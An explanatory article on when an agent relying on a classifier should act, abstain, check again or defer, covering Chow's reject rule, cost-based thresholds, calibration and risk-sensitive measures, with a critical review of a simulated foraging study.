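# Acting on uncertainty or trusting the classifier: abstention, cautious thresholds and the costs of error

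## What does it mean to act on uncertainty instead of on a label?

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as brain scans into "tumour" or "no tumour", or shapes in the grass into "food" or "predator". An agent that relies on one, whether an animal, a robot or a doctor with a diagnostic program, can treat the class as settled, or it can use the probability behind the class to decide whether to act, hold back, look again or ask somebody. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025), a survey of such methods, traces the idea of a classifier that can abstain to work Chow published in 1970.

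### From input to label

*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (Ferrer, 2022) describes how most machine-learning systems reach a decision in two separate stages. The first turns the input into a score for each class, and the second turns the scores into a decision. The scores may be raw numbers on no particular scale. A function called softmax commonly converts them into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total, so that the results sum to one. If a blurred shape scores 1.24 for food and 1.20 for predator, softmax gives food a probability of 51%. If a sharper shape scores 5.60 for food and 1.00 for predator, food gets 99%.

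The usual rule then picks the most probable class and passes on only its name. Both shapes are now labelled "food", so an agent that sees only the label cannot tell them apart. The software library scikit-learn works this way by default, with a fixed cut-off at 50% when there are two classes. In an example from scikit-learn's *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, four inputs have probabilities of 6%, 6%, 96% and 96% for class 1 and receive the labels 0, 0, 1 and 1. Probabilities of 49%, 49%, 51% and 51% would have produced the same labels.

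The same guide compares the prediction to a chance of rain and the decision to whether to take an umbrella. Two people with the same forecast can sensibly decide differently if one of them is carrying a cello. The possible decisions also don't have to match the classes one for one. In Ferrer's medical example, the classes are "tumour" and "no tumour", but the doctor can operate, send the patient home, or order more tests if the scan leaves too much doubt to do either. Ferrer shows that picking the most probable class is the best policy in general only when there is one decision per class and all mistakes are equally bad.

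An agent's confidence is the probability it assigns to its chosen class being right. The rest of this discussion is about what an agent does with that number.

### Four rules and one belief

Suppose a forager's classifier puts an object at 60% food and 40% predator.

If the forager trusts the label, it approaches because food is the more probable class. It would do the same whether the probability of food were 60% or 99%.

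A threshold rule allows action only when confidence exceeds a set level. *Risk-Aware Decision Policies for Agents Under Noisy Perception* (Szczecina, 2026) sets that level at 65% in a simulation of animals foraging among predators. At 60% confidence, the forager abstains, meaning it does not act on the prediction. The threshold also applies to fleeing, so the forager flees only when the probability of a predator exceeds 65%.

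With a checking rule, low confidence makes the forager pay for another observation. Say the second look turns up a cue that is three times as common in food as in predators. By Bayes' rule the odds of 60 to 40 become 180 to 40, or 82% food, and the forager approaches. If the cue were three times as common in predators, the odds would become 60 to 120. The probability of a predator would then be 67%, just over the threshold, and the forager would flee. (Szczecina's own names for the label-trusting, threshold and checking rules are "blind", "skeptical" and "verify".)

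Deferral hands the case to a person or another system. In *Rethinking and Recomputing the Value of Machine Learning Models*, Sayin, Yang and colleagues describe software that guesses what a customer wants and starts an automatic process to handle it. When confidence is low, the software passes the customer to a human agent. The company would prefer to avoid that, but starting the wrong process is worse. Whether 60% confidence justifies deferral depends on who takes over. Leaving aside the cost of asking, it makes sense to defer to someone who gets 90% of such cases right, but not to someone who gets 55% right. Ruggieri and Pugnana therefore treat the human expert as a second predictor who makes errors, costs money and may have information the machine lacks, such as a further test result.

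### Abstaining has consequences too

An agent that abstains from choosing a label still does something. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres in the next second, whatever its software concludes about the shape ahead. If the default is to hold speed, abstaining has the same physical result as the label "harmless". If the default is to brake, it has the same result as the label "obstacle", along with some risk from the car behind. So a threshold rule is incomplete until it specifies what happens below the threshold. In the workflows that Sayin and colleagues describe, a rejected prediction leads either to a preset default or to a human, and those can differ greatly in cost.

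The default harms a forager more slowly. Szczecina's simulated animals lose energy at every time step, lose more when they stop to observe, and starve when the energy runs out. It is less clear what they do when they abstain, because Szczecina describes it in one place as a step in a random direction and in another as avoidance or inaction. The difference could matter because a random step, unlike a retreat, may carry the animal towards a predator.

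### Two ways to be wrong

A false approach is the error of treating something dangerous as safe, as when a forager mistakes a predator for food and walks up to it. A forager that runs from a berry bush has responded to a false alarm. The terms "false positive" and "false negative" are ambiguous here because they depend on which class is called positive. A false approach is a false negative if the positive class is "predator" and a false positive if it is "food".

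The two errors are seldom equally harmful. In Szczecina's setting, a false alarm means a missed meal, while a false approach can be fatal. Similarly, the scikit-learn guide points out that doctors screening for cancer may want to flag a patient at a probability far below 50%, since missing a cancer does much more harm than ordering further tests. An agent may therefore need more confidence for one act than for another, and accuracy alone is a poor measure of how well it does.

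### Ten cases

Whether the agent can use its confidence depends on how the confidence figures relate to what happens. The table below is an invented record of ten encounters. The last three columns give the confidence figures that three different classifiers might have attached to the same labels.

| Case | Label | Truth | Graded confidence | Flat confidence | Inflated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
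| 1 | food | food | 80% | 70% | 99% |
| 2 | food | food | 80% | 70% | 99% |
| 3 | food | predator | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| 4 | predator | predator | 80% | 70% | 99% |
| 5 | predator | predator | 80% | 70% | 99% |
| 6 | food | food | 60% | 70% | 99% |
| 7 | food | predator | 60% | 70% | 90% |
| 8 | food | food | 60% | 70% | 99% |
| 9 | predator | food | 60% | 70% | 90% |
| 10 | predator | predator | 60% | 70% | 99% |

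Calibration is agreement between confidence and observed accuracy. The graded figures are calibrated on this record: of the five labels at 80%, four are right, and of the five at 60%, three are right. The flat figures are calibrated as well, since seven of the ten labels are right. The inflated figures are not. Three labels carry 90% confidence and all three are wrong. (Ten cases are enough to explain the idea and far too few to test a real classifier. One that was right only 60% of the time would still get at least four out of five right about one time in three.)

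Ranking, meaning how reliably right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, is separate from calibration. The flat figures are calibrated but don't rank the answers at all. Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, describe the extreme case of a system that ignores its input and always outputs the base rates, meaning how common each class is overall. Such a system is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling one input from another. The inflated figures are badly calibrated but rank perfectly, because every right answer gets 99% and every wrong one gets 90%. The ranking of the graded figures falls in between. Of the 21 possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right answer has higher confidence in eight, lower in three and the same in ten.

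For a threshold rule, good ranking means that a useful threshold exists, and good calibration means that the agent can tell from the number itself how much risk it is taking. A forager with the inflated figures could set its threshold at 95% and never make a mistake on this record. But it would have to learn that from past outcomes, because it couldn't tell from "90%" alone that those answers are always wrong, and a threshold of 65% would accept all ten cases. Ferrer and Ramos conclude that calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for probabilities to be useful, and that miscalibration is comparatively easy to repair by passing the outputs through a correction fitted on other data. No such correction would help the flat figures, because it would change all ten identical numbers to the same new value.

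Two further quantities describe what a threshold rule achieves. Ruggieri and Pugnana define coverage as the share of cases on which the system gives its prediction instead of abstaining, and selective risk as the average loss on those cases alone, which is simply the error rate if every error counts as one:

coverage = cases acted on ÷ all cases

selective risk = errors among the cases acted on ÷ cases acted on

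With the graded figures and a threshold of 65%, the forager acts on cases 1 to 5 and abstains on the rest. Coverage is 5 ÷ 10, or 50%. One of those five labels is wrong, so selective risk is 1 ÷ 5, or 20%. A forager that trusts the labels acts on every case, with 100% coverage and a 30% error rate. At a threshold of 85%, coverage falls to zero and selective risk is undefined. An agent can achieve a low selective risk by hardly ever acting, so neither figure means much without the other. Designers usually either cap the risk and seek the most coverage, or set a minimum coverage and seek the least risk.

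Selective risk also doesn't reflect how much harm each error does or what is lost by abstaining. The label-trusting forager wrongly approaches a predator twice (cases 3 and 7) and wrongly avoids food once (case 9). If abstaining means keeping away, the threshold forager escapes the predator in case 7 but still approaches the one in case 3. It also gives up the food in cases 6 and 8, and both foragers miss the food in case 9. Avoiding one predator is worth losing two meals if predators kill but not if they only scratch, yet the error rate drops from 30% to 20% in both situations.

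### Noise and inexperience

An agent can be 60% confident for two different reasons. The input may be too poor to settle the matter, as when fog blurs the shape, or the agent may have seen too few shapes like it to know what it is. The first is called aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance or noise in the case itself, and the second is called epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance.

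Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, use a coin and a word to illustrate the difference between uncertainty that more information can't reduce and uncertainty that it can. Nobody can predict the toss of a fair coin with better than 50% accuracy. Someone who knows no Swahili is just as unsure whether "kichwa" means "head" or "tail", but can look it up in a dictionary. A single probability doesn't show this difference, because an agent certain that a coin is fair and an agent with no idea how the coin is weighted will both give heads a probability of one half. The paper acknowledges that the distinction may not matter if the agent has to answer immediately, but it does matter when the agent can refuse, delay or gather more information.

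Ten thousand more training encounters in the same fog would make the 60% more exact without making the shape any clearer. A better measurement can help. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap on one measured feature but become separable when the learner adds another, and *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty, makes the same point. So noise is irreducible only while the agent keeps looking in the same way. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, describes a direct conflict of definitions. If a model is too simple for its task, some of its error will remain however much data it gets. One school therefore counts that error as aleatoric, and another does not, because a better model would remove it.

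The two origins also call for different grounds for abstaining. Ruggieri and Pugnana distinguish ambiguity rejection, which withholds an answer near the boundary between classes, from novelty rejection, which withholds one when the input is unlike the training data. Their example of the latter is a medical model that gives no prediction for patients younger than those in its training set. A simple confidence threshold suits ambiguity better than novelty, because a classifier can assign high confidence to things it has never learned to recognise. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reproduce an image that a neural network misidentifies as a typewriter keyboard with 83% certainty, so a threshold of 65% would have accepted that answer.

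Experience normally reduces doubt due to inexperience, but it has to be the right sort. Young (2026) proves this with a small construction in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. All the training cases come from one setting, where the labels are fair coin flips. The agent must predict a label in another setting, where a hidden fact fixes the label. A million more cases from the training setting leave the agent only 50% confident, while one labelled case from the other setting makes it certain.

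## How confident must an agent be before it acts?

How confident an agent must be before it acts depends on the benefit of a right action and the harm of a wrong one. An agent that can quantify both can calculate its threshold instead of picking one that sounds cautious.

### Gains and losses

Suppose a forager gains G by approaching food, loses L by approaching a predator, and gets nothing by staying away. If p is the probability that the object is food, then on average

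value of approaching = p × G − (1 − p) × L

Staying away is worth zero, so the forager should approach only when this figure is positive. Collecting the terms in p gives p × (L + G) > L, or

p > L ÷ (L + G)

If the loss L from a wrong approach is 10 and the gain G from a correct one is 1, the threshold is L/(L + G) = 10/11, or about 91%. The expected value of approaching is 0.6 − 4 = −3.4 at 60% confidence and 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 at 95%. Ferrer derives the same formula from the losses caused by the two errors, counting the missed meal as the loss from wrongly staying away.

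The threshold depends only on the ratio of L to G. It is 50% if the two are equal, 80% if L is four times G, and 99% if L is a hundred times G. If abstaining is worth nothing, the 65% threshold in Szczecina's foraging simulation implies that an animal loses a little under twice as much from a wrong approach as it gains from a right one. That loss seems small when the mistake means meeting a predator that can kill.

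The probability p already includes the base rates, so the threshold stays at 91% whether predators are common or rare, but the base rates change how much evidence the forager needs to reach it. If food and predators are equally common, the forager needs a cue that is more than 10 times as common in food as in predators. If nine objects in ten are food, the cue needs to be only about 1.1 times as common in food, and if one in ten is food, it must be more than 90 times as common.

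### When abstaining has a price

In many tasks, abstaining has a downside. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Score-Based Multi-Class Abstention*, give the example of a bank's telephone system that may cancel a customer's credit card after misunderstanding a request. If the system abstains, the bank only has to pay a human operator to take the call.

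Chow worked out the best rule for such cases in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Say an error costs E, abstaining costs A, and a right action costs nothing. With confidence p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × E. The agent should act when that is less than A, which means when

p > 1 − A ÷ E

If handing a case to the operator carries a loss of 1 and an error carries a loss of 5, the threshold is 1 − 1/5, or 80%. At 85% confidence, the expected loss from acting is 0.75, so the system should act. At 75% it is 1.25, so the system should hand the case to the operator.

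The forager's threshold is a special case of Chow's rule. Staying away is worse than a correct approach by G, and a wrong approach is worse than a correct one by L + G. Putting these values into Chow's formula gives a threshold of 1 − G ÷ (L + G), which equals L ÷ (L + G).

Chow also found that the error rate can be calculated from the rate of abstention. Suppose that raising the threshold from 80% to 82% makes an agent abstain on 100 more cases. If its probabilities are right, its average confidence in those cases was about 81%, so about 19 of them would have been errors. By adding up such slices, a designer can work out the error rate at any threshold without checking a single answer. (This depends entirely on the probabilities being right.)

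If abstaining has no cost, the threshold is 100% and the agent acts only when it is certain. With two classes and equally costly errors, the more probable class has a probability of at least 50%, so acting on it has an expected cost of at most half an error. Abstaining is never worthwhile if it costs more than that. Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri (2016), in *Learning with Rejection*, make the same point by noting that even a random guess costs only half an error on average. The limit is higher with more classes. An agent choosing among ten classes may be only 10% confident in its best guess, so abstaining can be worthwhile at up to 90% of the cost of an error.

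When some errors are worse than others, each action needs its own confidence threshold. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* states the general form of Chow's principle, which is to abstain when the expected loss from the best available prediction exceeds the loss from abstaining. Suppose a forager loses 10 by approaching a predator, 1 by fleeing from food, and 0.5 by staying where it is. If p is the probability of food, it should approach when (1 − p) × 10 is below 0.5, which means p is above 95%. It should flee when p × 1 is below 0.5, which means p is below 50%. Between those two probabilities it should stay put.

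### Judging a bet by its worst outcomes

A forager with a threshold of 91% chooses by comparing average outcomes. It is cautious because acting wrongly does much more harm than wrongly holding back. A risk-sensitive rule gives bad outcomes more weight than they have in those averages.

An agent that maximizes expected value will accept a bet that gains 1 or loses 20 only if it is more than 20/21 (about 95.2%) confident of winning.

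Another agent judges the bet by its conditional value at risk, the average of the worst outcomes up to some share of the total probability. Let that share be 5%, and let q be the chance of losing. If q is 5% or more, the worst 5% consists entirely of losses and averages −20. If q is smaller, the worst 5% contains all the losses, and wins fill the rest:

average of the worst 5% = [(0.05 − q) × 1 − q × 20] ÷ 0.05

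The average of the worst 5% of outcomes is positive only if 21 × q is less than 0.05, so q must be below 0.24% and the agent needs a confidence of about 99.8%. At 97% confidence the two agents disagree sharply, because the bet is worth 0.97 − 0.60 = 0.37 on average but its worst 5% of outcomes average −11.6.

A smaller share makes the agent more cautious. At 100%, the rule is the same as expected value. At 1%, the threshold for this bet rises to 99.95%, and as the share approaches zero, the agent refuses any bet it could lose. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (2017) describes expected cost as risk-neutral and worst-case assessment as extremely risk-averse, and proposes conditions that a sensible risk measure for robots should meet.

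Value at risk, a simpler measure than conditional value at risk, considers only the outcome at the edge of the worst 5%. If the chance of losing is 4%, the outcome at the edge is a win, so the bet passes, and it would still pass if the loss were 20,000. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, argue that the conditional version accounts for losses beyond that edge. Under value at risk, two bets can also look safe separately but dangerous together. If two independent bets each have a 4% chance of losing, each passes alone, but the chance of losing at least one is 7.8%, so the outcome at the edge for the pair is a loss of 19. In 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets standards for bank supervision, replaced value at risk with the conditional version for assessing market risk.

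On this one bet, the risk-sensitive agent that insists on 99.8% confidence behaves exactly like an expected-value agent that puts the loss at 419 instead of 20, because 419/420 is also 99.8%. If 20 already covers all the harm, the extra caution counts some of it twice. It can also mean giving up large gains. Offered a thousand independent bets at 97% confidence, an agent that applied the 5% test to each bet separately would refuse them all. An agent that accepted them all would gain about 370 on average, and even the worst 5% of such series would end with an average profit of more than 100.

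A risk-sensitive rule is easier to defend when losses don't average out. The bet may come only once, one cause may produce many losses at once, or a single loss may prevent the agent from betting again. The rule may also be defensible when the loss falls on someone who gets no share of the gains, since a good average doesn't help that person. If the designer simply set the loss too low, correcting that figure is clearer than using a risk-sensitive rule.

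### Can one confidence level serve every task?

The formulas suggest that no single confidence threshold suits every task, because costs differ between tasks and can also differ between cases within a task. For example, the cost of deferring to an expert depends on the expert's chance of being right, which in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) varies from case to case. Suppose all errors cost the same, and a radiologist reads 95% of clear scans correctly and 70% of blurred ones. A program with 80% confidence should then hand over a clear scan and keep a blurred one.

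A fixed level is still attractive because it is simple. Philosophers have a version of it called the threshold view of belief, which holds that a person believes something outright once the probability they assign it passes a certain level. People can't easily keep track of a probability for everything, and a settled belief lets them stop inquiring and act.

An example in *A Normative Comparison of Threshold Views Through Computer Simulations* (Huang, 2022) casts doubt on a fixed level of required confidence. On an ordinary day, Huang believes that Toronto's first metro leaves at 6 a.m. and acts on it without checking. The day before an early flight, she checks the timetable, although she is no less confident about the time. Some philosophers conclude that higher stakes raise the level of confidence needed for belief, while others hold that stakes don't affect it.

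Huang compares these views in a simulation of doctors working under time pressure. The doctors must identify which of 5 to 15 diseases a patient has. Each disease corresponds to a coin with a different bias, and each test result is one flip of the patient's coin. After every flip, the doctors update their probabilities by Bayes' rule, starting from accurate base rates, and they treat the patient as soon as they believe a diagnosis. A simulation lasts up to 100 time steps, and the risk of death grows at each one. The right treatment divides the current risk by 1.5 to 2.5, while the wrong one halves the patient's current chance of survival. The stakes are the number of patients with the same disease, from one to five, and the score is the expected number of survivors.

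Huang ran each of the five types of doctor 3,000 times at each of the 11 difficulty levels, which are set by the number of possible diseases. Some types consider every disease, and others work from a shortlist of the most probable ones. The results were as follows.

| Diseases considered | Confidence needed | Did well | Did poorly |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90% | Easy problems, above all with high stakes | Difficult problems |
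| All | Typically 85% for one patient, rising to 95% for five | Easy problems, above all with low stakes | Difficult problems with high stakes |
| The four most probable | 90% | Difficult problems with high stakes | No clear weakness |
| The two most probable for one patient, rising to six for five | 90% | Difficult problems with low stakes, easy ones with high stakes | Easy problems with low stakes |
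| The same stakes-dependent shortlist | 100% | Nowhere | Everywhere |

The doctors who needed certainty reached no diagnosis in 75% of their runs. The other four types scored about the same when averaged over all conditions, but their ranking changed with difficulty and stakes. When there were few possible diseases, everyone decided quickly and accuracy mattered more. When there were many, the doctors with shortlists did better because they decided sooner, even though their lists sometimes left out the true disease.

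Doctors who considered every disease and raised their threshold with the stakes became less accurate overall as the stakes rose. Huang scores a right treatment as 1, a wrong one as −1 and no treatment as 0. At higher stakes, the diagnoses these doctors reached were more likely to be right, but they reached one less often and so left more patients untreated.

Huang's settings help to explain why caution did badly. A patient left untreated for all 100 steps has at most a 14% chance of survival, while one who gets the wrong treatment near the start still has almost 50%, so never deciding is worse than an early mistake. Huang acknowledges that the stricter threshold might be warranted if errors were penalized more heavily.

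The other feature is the meaning of "stakes". Treating five patients instead of one multiplies the benefit of the right treatment, the harm of the wrong one and the harm of delay by the same amount. Their ratios stay the same, so a doctor who goes by expected value has no reason to change the threshold. The early flight, by contrast, makes a mistake about the timetable much worse without making a correct belief more rewarding. The simulation is therefore evidence against raising the threshold merely because more is at stake, but it doesn't settle whether to raise it when errors become more harmful relative to the benefit of being right.

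Huang concludes that a rule flexible enough to do well everywhere may be too complicated to simplify anyone's reasoning. She says some settings, including the 90% threshold, are arbitrary, and that changing them could change how the strategies rank. But she doubts that any one strategy would then do best in every realistic context.

### Learning when to abstain

Chow's rule assumes that the agent knows the true probabilities. Most classifiers produce a score that is used in place of those probabilities, and a threshold on that score can fail even if the classifier is the best of the permitted type. Cortes and colleagues show this with a classifier that can only divide a line at one point.

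Distance from a classifier's cut can be a poor measure of confidence. In an invented example, a forager meets objects whose sizes are spread evenly from 0 to 10 centimetres. Those under 4 are equally likely to be food or predators, those from 4 to 6 are always predators, and those over 6 are always food. The best single cut is at 6, with everything larger labelled "food". If the forager uses distance from the cut as its confidence, it will have little confidence in its labels for objects of 5.9 and 6.1 centimetres, which are always right, and high confidence in its label for an object of 1 centimetre, which is right only half the time.

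Suppose the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.25 for abstaining. A forager that acts on every object has an average penalty of 0.20, because it gets half of the smallest 40% wrong. No threshold on distance from the cut lowers that average, because the forager would have to abstain on many easy cases before it reached the hard ones. If it abstains on everything under 4 centimetres instead, its average penalty falls to 0.10. The distance threshold fails because distance from the cut is a poor substitute for the forager's true chance of being right. If the forager had known that this chance was 50% for the small objects, applying Chow's rule would also have led it to abstain on them.

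Cortes and colleagues conclude that thresholding confidence is generally suboptimal unless the classifier is the best possible one, which uses the true probabilities. They instead train a predictor, which chooses the label, together with a rejector, which decides whether to act on it. Each error on an accepted case adds 1 to the training penalty, and each rejected case adds a set amount for abstaining. This total is hard to minimise directly, so they minimise a smoother upper bound on it. The rejector can learn to abstain anywhere, including far from the boundary between the classes.

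The researchers compared the learned rejector with a leading confidence-based method on seven public data sets, again with a penalty of 0.25 for abstaining. The learned rejector had a lower average penalty on six of them, and the difference was statistically significant on five. On the "skin" data set, its average penalty was 0.043, compared with 0.158 for the confidence-based method. It abstained on 5% of the cases there and got 3% of the rest wrong. When the researchers adjusted the confidence threshold so that both methods abstained equally often, the confidence-based method still got 13.5% wrong. The learned rejector did slightly worse on the "liver" data set, where it abstained on 98% of cases. Its average penalty was 0.248, compared with 0.236 for the confidence-based method, and was almost the same as if it had abstained every time.

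Training the predictor and rejector together is impractical if the predictor has already taken days to train. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention*, therefore also developed a version that leaves the predictor fixed and trains only the rejector. In tests on three image datasets, this version consistently did better than methods that treat "abstain" as one more class. The tests compared ways of learning to abstain, so they don't measure the gain over a plain threshold. Setting a separate threshold for each class is a smaller change, which *Multiple Reject Thresholds* recommends when the probabilities contain errors.

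Training a rule to decide when one model should defer to another isn't always worthwhile. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) examines systems in which one model answers the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a second model. The best rule takes account of how likely the second model is to be right, but running that model on every case to find out would defeat the purpose of passing on only some of them. A designer can instead train a rule to predict this from past cases, which can avoid handing over a case that the second model would also get wrong. If the second model is equally likely to err on every case, the first model's confidence is enough. If the available information can't predict where the second model will fail, the learned rule may end up doing the same as an ordinary confidence threshold.

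## What happened when simulated foragers trusted or doubted their labels?

Szczecina's foraging study tests the label-trusting, threshold and checking rules in the same simulated world while making the animals' senses steadily worse. It gives a rough measure of the benefits and drawbacks of doubting a label when a mistake can be fatal. The study is a preprint and may not have passed peer review. Szczecina isn't in the author index of the *ALIFE2026 Program* (2026), a tentative June schedule for an artificial-life conference, although the organisers had yet to choose some of the posters.

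### The simulated world

Each run starts with 50 animals, 150 items of food and 20 predators on a field of 100 by 100 units. The predators never move, so an animal encounters one only by going to it. A run lasts up to 750 steps, and Szczecina repeated the runs with 20 random seeds, each producing a different sequence of chance events.

An animal has two pieces of evidence about an object. One is a label, "food" or "predator", which is wrong with probability ε (epsilon), the noise level. The other is a number drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution that depends on what the object is, so that some values are more typical of food and others of predators. The animal starts from even odds and combines the two by Bayes' rule:

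odds of food = odds from the label × odds from the feature

Suppose the noise level is 0.2 and the label is "food". Food gets that label four times as often as predators do, so the odds that the object is food are 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If the feature has a value three times as typical of predators as of food, the odds fall to 4 to 3, or 57%. The label-trusting animal still approaches. The other two rules require a 65% probability of food, so the threshold animal abstains and the checking animal looks again.

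In the symmetric noise condition, the foragers' senses mislabel food as predators as often as they mislabel predators as food. In the asymmetric condition, they make the more dangerous error, mislabeling a predator as food, with probability 1.5 × ε. At a noise level of ε = 0.4, 60% of predators look like food.

### Longer lives and hungrier deaths

With noise of up to 0.1, animals following any of the three rules survived for close to 700 steps. The label-trusting animals lasted about 650 steps at 0.2 but only about 200 at 0.5. The checking animals survived longest at every noise level. The threshold animals generally fell between the two, but at the highest levels of asymmetric noise they did about as badly as the label-trusting ones.

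The rules may differ more at low noise than their near-tie suggests, because no animal can score more than 750. A run of this length would barely separate a rule that could keep animals alive for 3,000 steps from one that could keep them alive for 10,000.

Among checking animals, starvation accounted for a growing share of deaths as the noise increased. Szczecina's explanation is that they checked more often, and each check used time and energy that could have gone into feeding. That is plausible, but the share of deaths is an awkward measure for comparing rules. If predators cause eight out of ten deaths and caution prevents six of those, the share due to hunger rises from 20% to 50% even though no more animals starve. Counts of starved animals would be clearer. On average, the checking animals ate more over their lives than the others because they lived longer.

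Szczecina describes starvation as a low-cost failure and predation as a high-cost one. Since both kill the animal, it would be better to say that hunger leaves time to recover. An animal that has missed three meals can still find food, but one that has walked up to a predator may not survive to correct the mistake.

Under the label-trusting rule, the rate of false approaches rises with noise, peaks and then falls, even though the animals' senses keep getting worse. The rate falls because the animals die sooner and so have less time to make mistakes. Between noise levels of 0.2 and 0.5, the chance of mislabelling a predator rises by a factor of 2.5, while the average lifespan shrinks to less than a third of its length. Survivors may also be unusual, since an animal that happens to live far from any predator will last longer whatever rule it follows. Dividing false approaches by the number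 of predators that living animals assessed would correct for the shorter lives, but not for the survivors' unusual locations.

### Even odds in a field full of food

The animals assume that food and predators are equally common, but 150 of the 170 objects at the start (about 88%) are food. The table shows the resulting error in their beliefs when the noise is symmetric and the label is the only evidence.

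| Noise level | Animal's confidence in its label | Actual chance of food if the label is "food" | Actual chance of food if the label is "predator" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 99% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 97% | 65% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 95% | 76% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 92% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 88% | 88% |

At a noise level of 0.3, for example, 45 of the 150 food items and 14 of the 20 predators carry the label "predator". So 45 of those 59 objects, or 76%, are food. The animal, however, is 70% confident that each of them is a predator. Once the noise passes about 0.12, most objects with a "predator" label are food. (These figures describe the start of a run. The share of food drops later if the animals eat it faster than the simulation replaces it.)

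A 24% chance of meeting a predator may still be an excellent reason to flee. The animals assume that food and predators are equally common, when food is actually 7.5 times as common, and this mistake makes them more careful than their threshold suggests. An animal with a 65% threshold approaches only if the evidence favours food by at least 65 to 35, or 1.86 to 1. In the real mixture, that evidence gives odds of about 13.9 to 1, so the animal approaches only when the actual chance of food is at least 93%. A label-trusting animal, which approaches whenever food seems more probable than not, in practice requires an 88% chance.

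A 65% threshold is too low for a deadly predator because it implies a loss of less than twice the gain. A 93% threshold implies a loss of 13.9 times the gain, which is more believable. But Szczecina didn't derive either figure from the losses in the simulation. The low threshold and the mistaken base rate partly cancel out by luck.

Correcting the base rate without also raising the threshold could make the animals worse off. If the threshold animal used the true base rate but kept its 65% threshold, then at a noise level of 0.3 it would assign, from the label alone, a 95% chance of food to objects labelled "food" and a 76% chance to objects labelled "predator". Both are above 65%, so it would approach every object it met, and at the start roughly one in eight would be a predator.

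### How different were the rules?

Szczecina tested only one threshold, 65% confidence, so the study doesn't show how well a threshold rule performs with a sensibly chosen threshold. It also doesn't separate the benefit of checking from the effect of checking below that particular threshold. A fairer test would tune each rule on one set of runs and compare the rules on another.

Over much of the noise range, the threshold rule also had little chance to differ from the label-trusting rule. With even base rates and symmetric noise, the label alone gives a confidence of 1 − ε, which stays above 65% until the noise level reaches 0.35. Below that level, the two rules differ only when the feature contradicts the label strongly enough, as in the example where 80% became 57%. Above it, the threshold animal approaches only if the feature also favours food. At a noise level of 0.4, a "food" label gives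 odds of 1.5 to 1, and the feature has to favour food by a further 1.24 to 1 before the animal will approach.

It is also somewhat unclear what the label-trusting animals were doing, because Szczecina sometimes describes them as acting on the noisy label and sometimes as acting on a belief that combines the label with the feature. Suppose again that the label "food" gives odds of 4 to 1, but that the feature now favours "predator" by 5 to 1. An animal that follows the label approaches, while one that follows the more probable class flees, because the combined odds of food are 4 to 5. If the label-trusting animals ignored the feature, some of their poor survival comes from discarding half of their evidence, which can be fixed without a threshold. At a symmetric noise level of 0.5, they would have been choosing at random while the other animals still had a useful cue.

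It is unclear whether abstaining means taking a random step or staying away, which causes a similar problem. These predators can't chase anything, so an animal that keeps still is safe from them. If the threshold animals wandered whenever they were unsure, that could help explain why they did so badly at the highest levels of asymmetric noise, when they would have been unsure much of the time. Another possible reason is that a threshold prevents only the mistakes an animal makes when it is unsure. If the animals underestimated how often predators were mistaken for food, they would have approached some of them with high confidence.

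The checking rule may also have performed better because the predators did not move. When labels are random, another label adds no information, so any benefit from checking must come from the feature or from the time the animal spends standing still. If the predators hunted, standing still to check again could increase the animal's risk of being eaten.

### Do the animals change their strategy?

Szczecina concludes that no rule is best at every noise level, and recommends the label-trusting rule when noise is low, the threshold rule when it is moderate and the checking rule when it is high. The study's survival curves don't support this, since the checking animals did best at every noise level. The recommendation might still make sense if it took into account factors that survival time doesn't include. At low noise the three rules perform so similarly that a designer could reasonably prefer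 the simplest, particularly if checking needs extra equipment or delays something urgent.

The study also reports that the animals move from "exploratory to conservative strategies" as uncertainty grows, with the change coming at a noise level of about 0.2 to 0.3. However, the simulated animals learn nothing and follow the same rule throughout. More noise lowers their confidence, so the same 65% threshold produces more abstentions and more checks, which is a change in behaviour rather than in strategy. The point at which survival starts to drop sharply also depends on the number of predators, the energy in a meal and the length of the run, so there is no reason to expect the same 0.2 to 0.3 range in other settings.

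*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that choose their own actions to maximise a utility, in tasks that may end abruptly when their resources run out. The risk of being cut off creates trade-offs that change what the agents do, even though nobody gives them a cautious rule. Szczecina names learning agents as a next step, and they would be needed to test whether foragers come to doubt their labels on their own.

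Some of the findings hold up well despite this. The animals faced the same field and the same noise whichever rule they followed, and those that trusted their labels survived for less than a third as long at a noise level of 0.5 as at 0.2. Taking another look lengthened lives in the simulation even though it used energy. It is believable that this caution increased starvation, although the size of the increase is uncertain. It is still largely unknown how much an animal gains from a threshold alone, with no second look.

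### Is it like training on mislabelled data?

Szczecina compares the foragers to classifiers that learn from data with some wrong labels. In this comparison, learning from a wrong label is like walking up to a predator, ignoring a doubtful example is like abstaining, and getting it relabelled is like checking. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth, 2025) cites a typical labelling error rate of at least 5%, even in well-established benchmark data sets.

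The first part of the comparison is sound, given how classifiers are trained. Most learn by reducing a penalty called cross-entropy, which is −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier assigns to the recorded label. The slope of this penalty is −1/p, so a small increase in p reduces the penalty at a rate of about 1.1 when p is 90% and 100 when p is 1%. If a photograph of a cat has been recorded as a dog, the penalty for not calling it a dog gets steeper as the classifier becomes surer that it is a cat.

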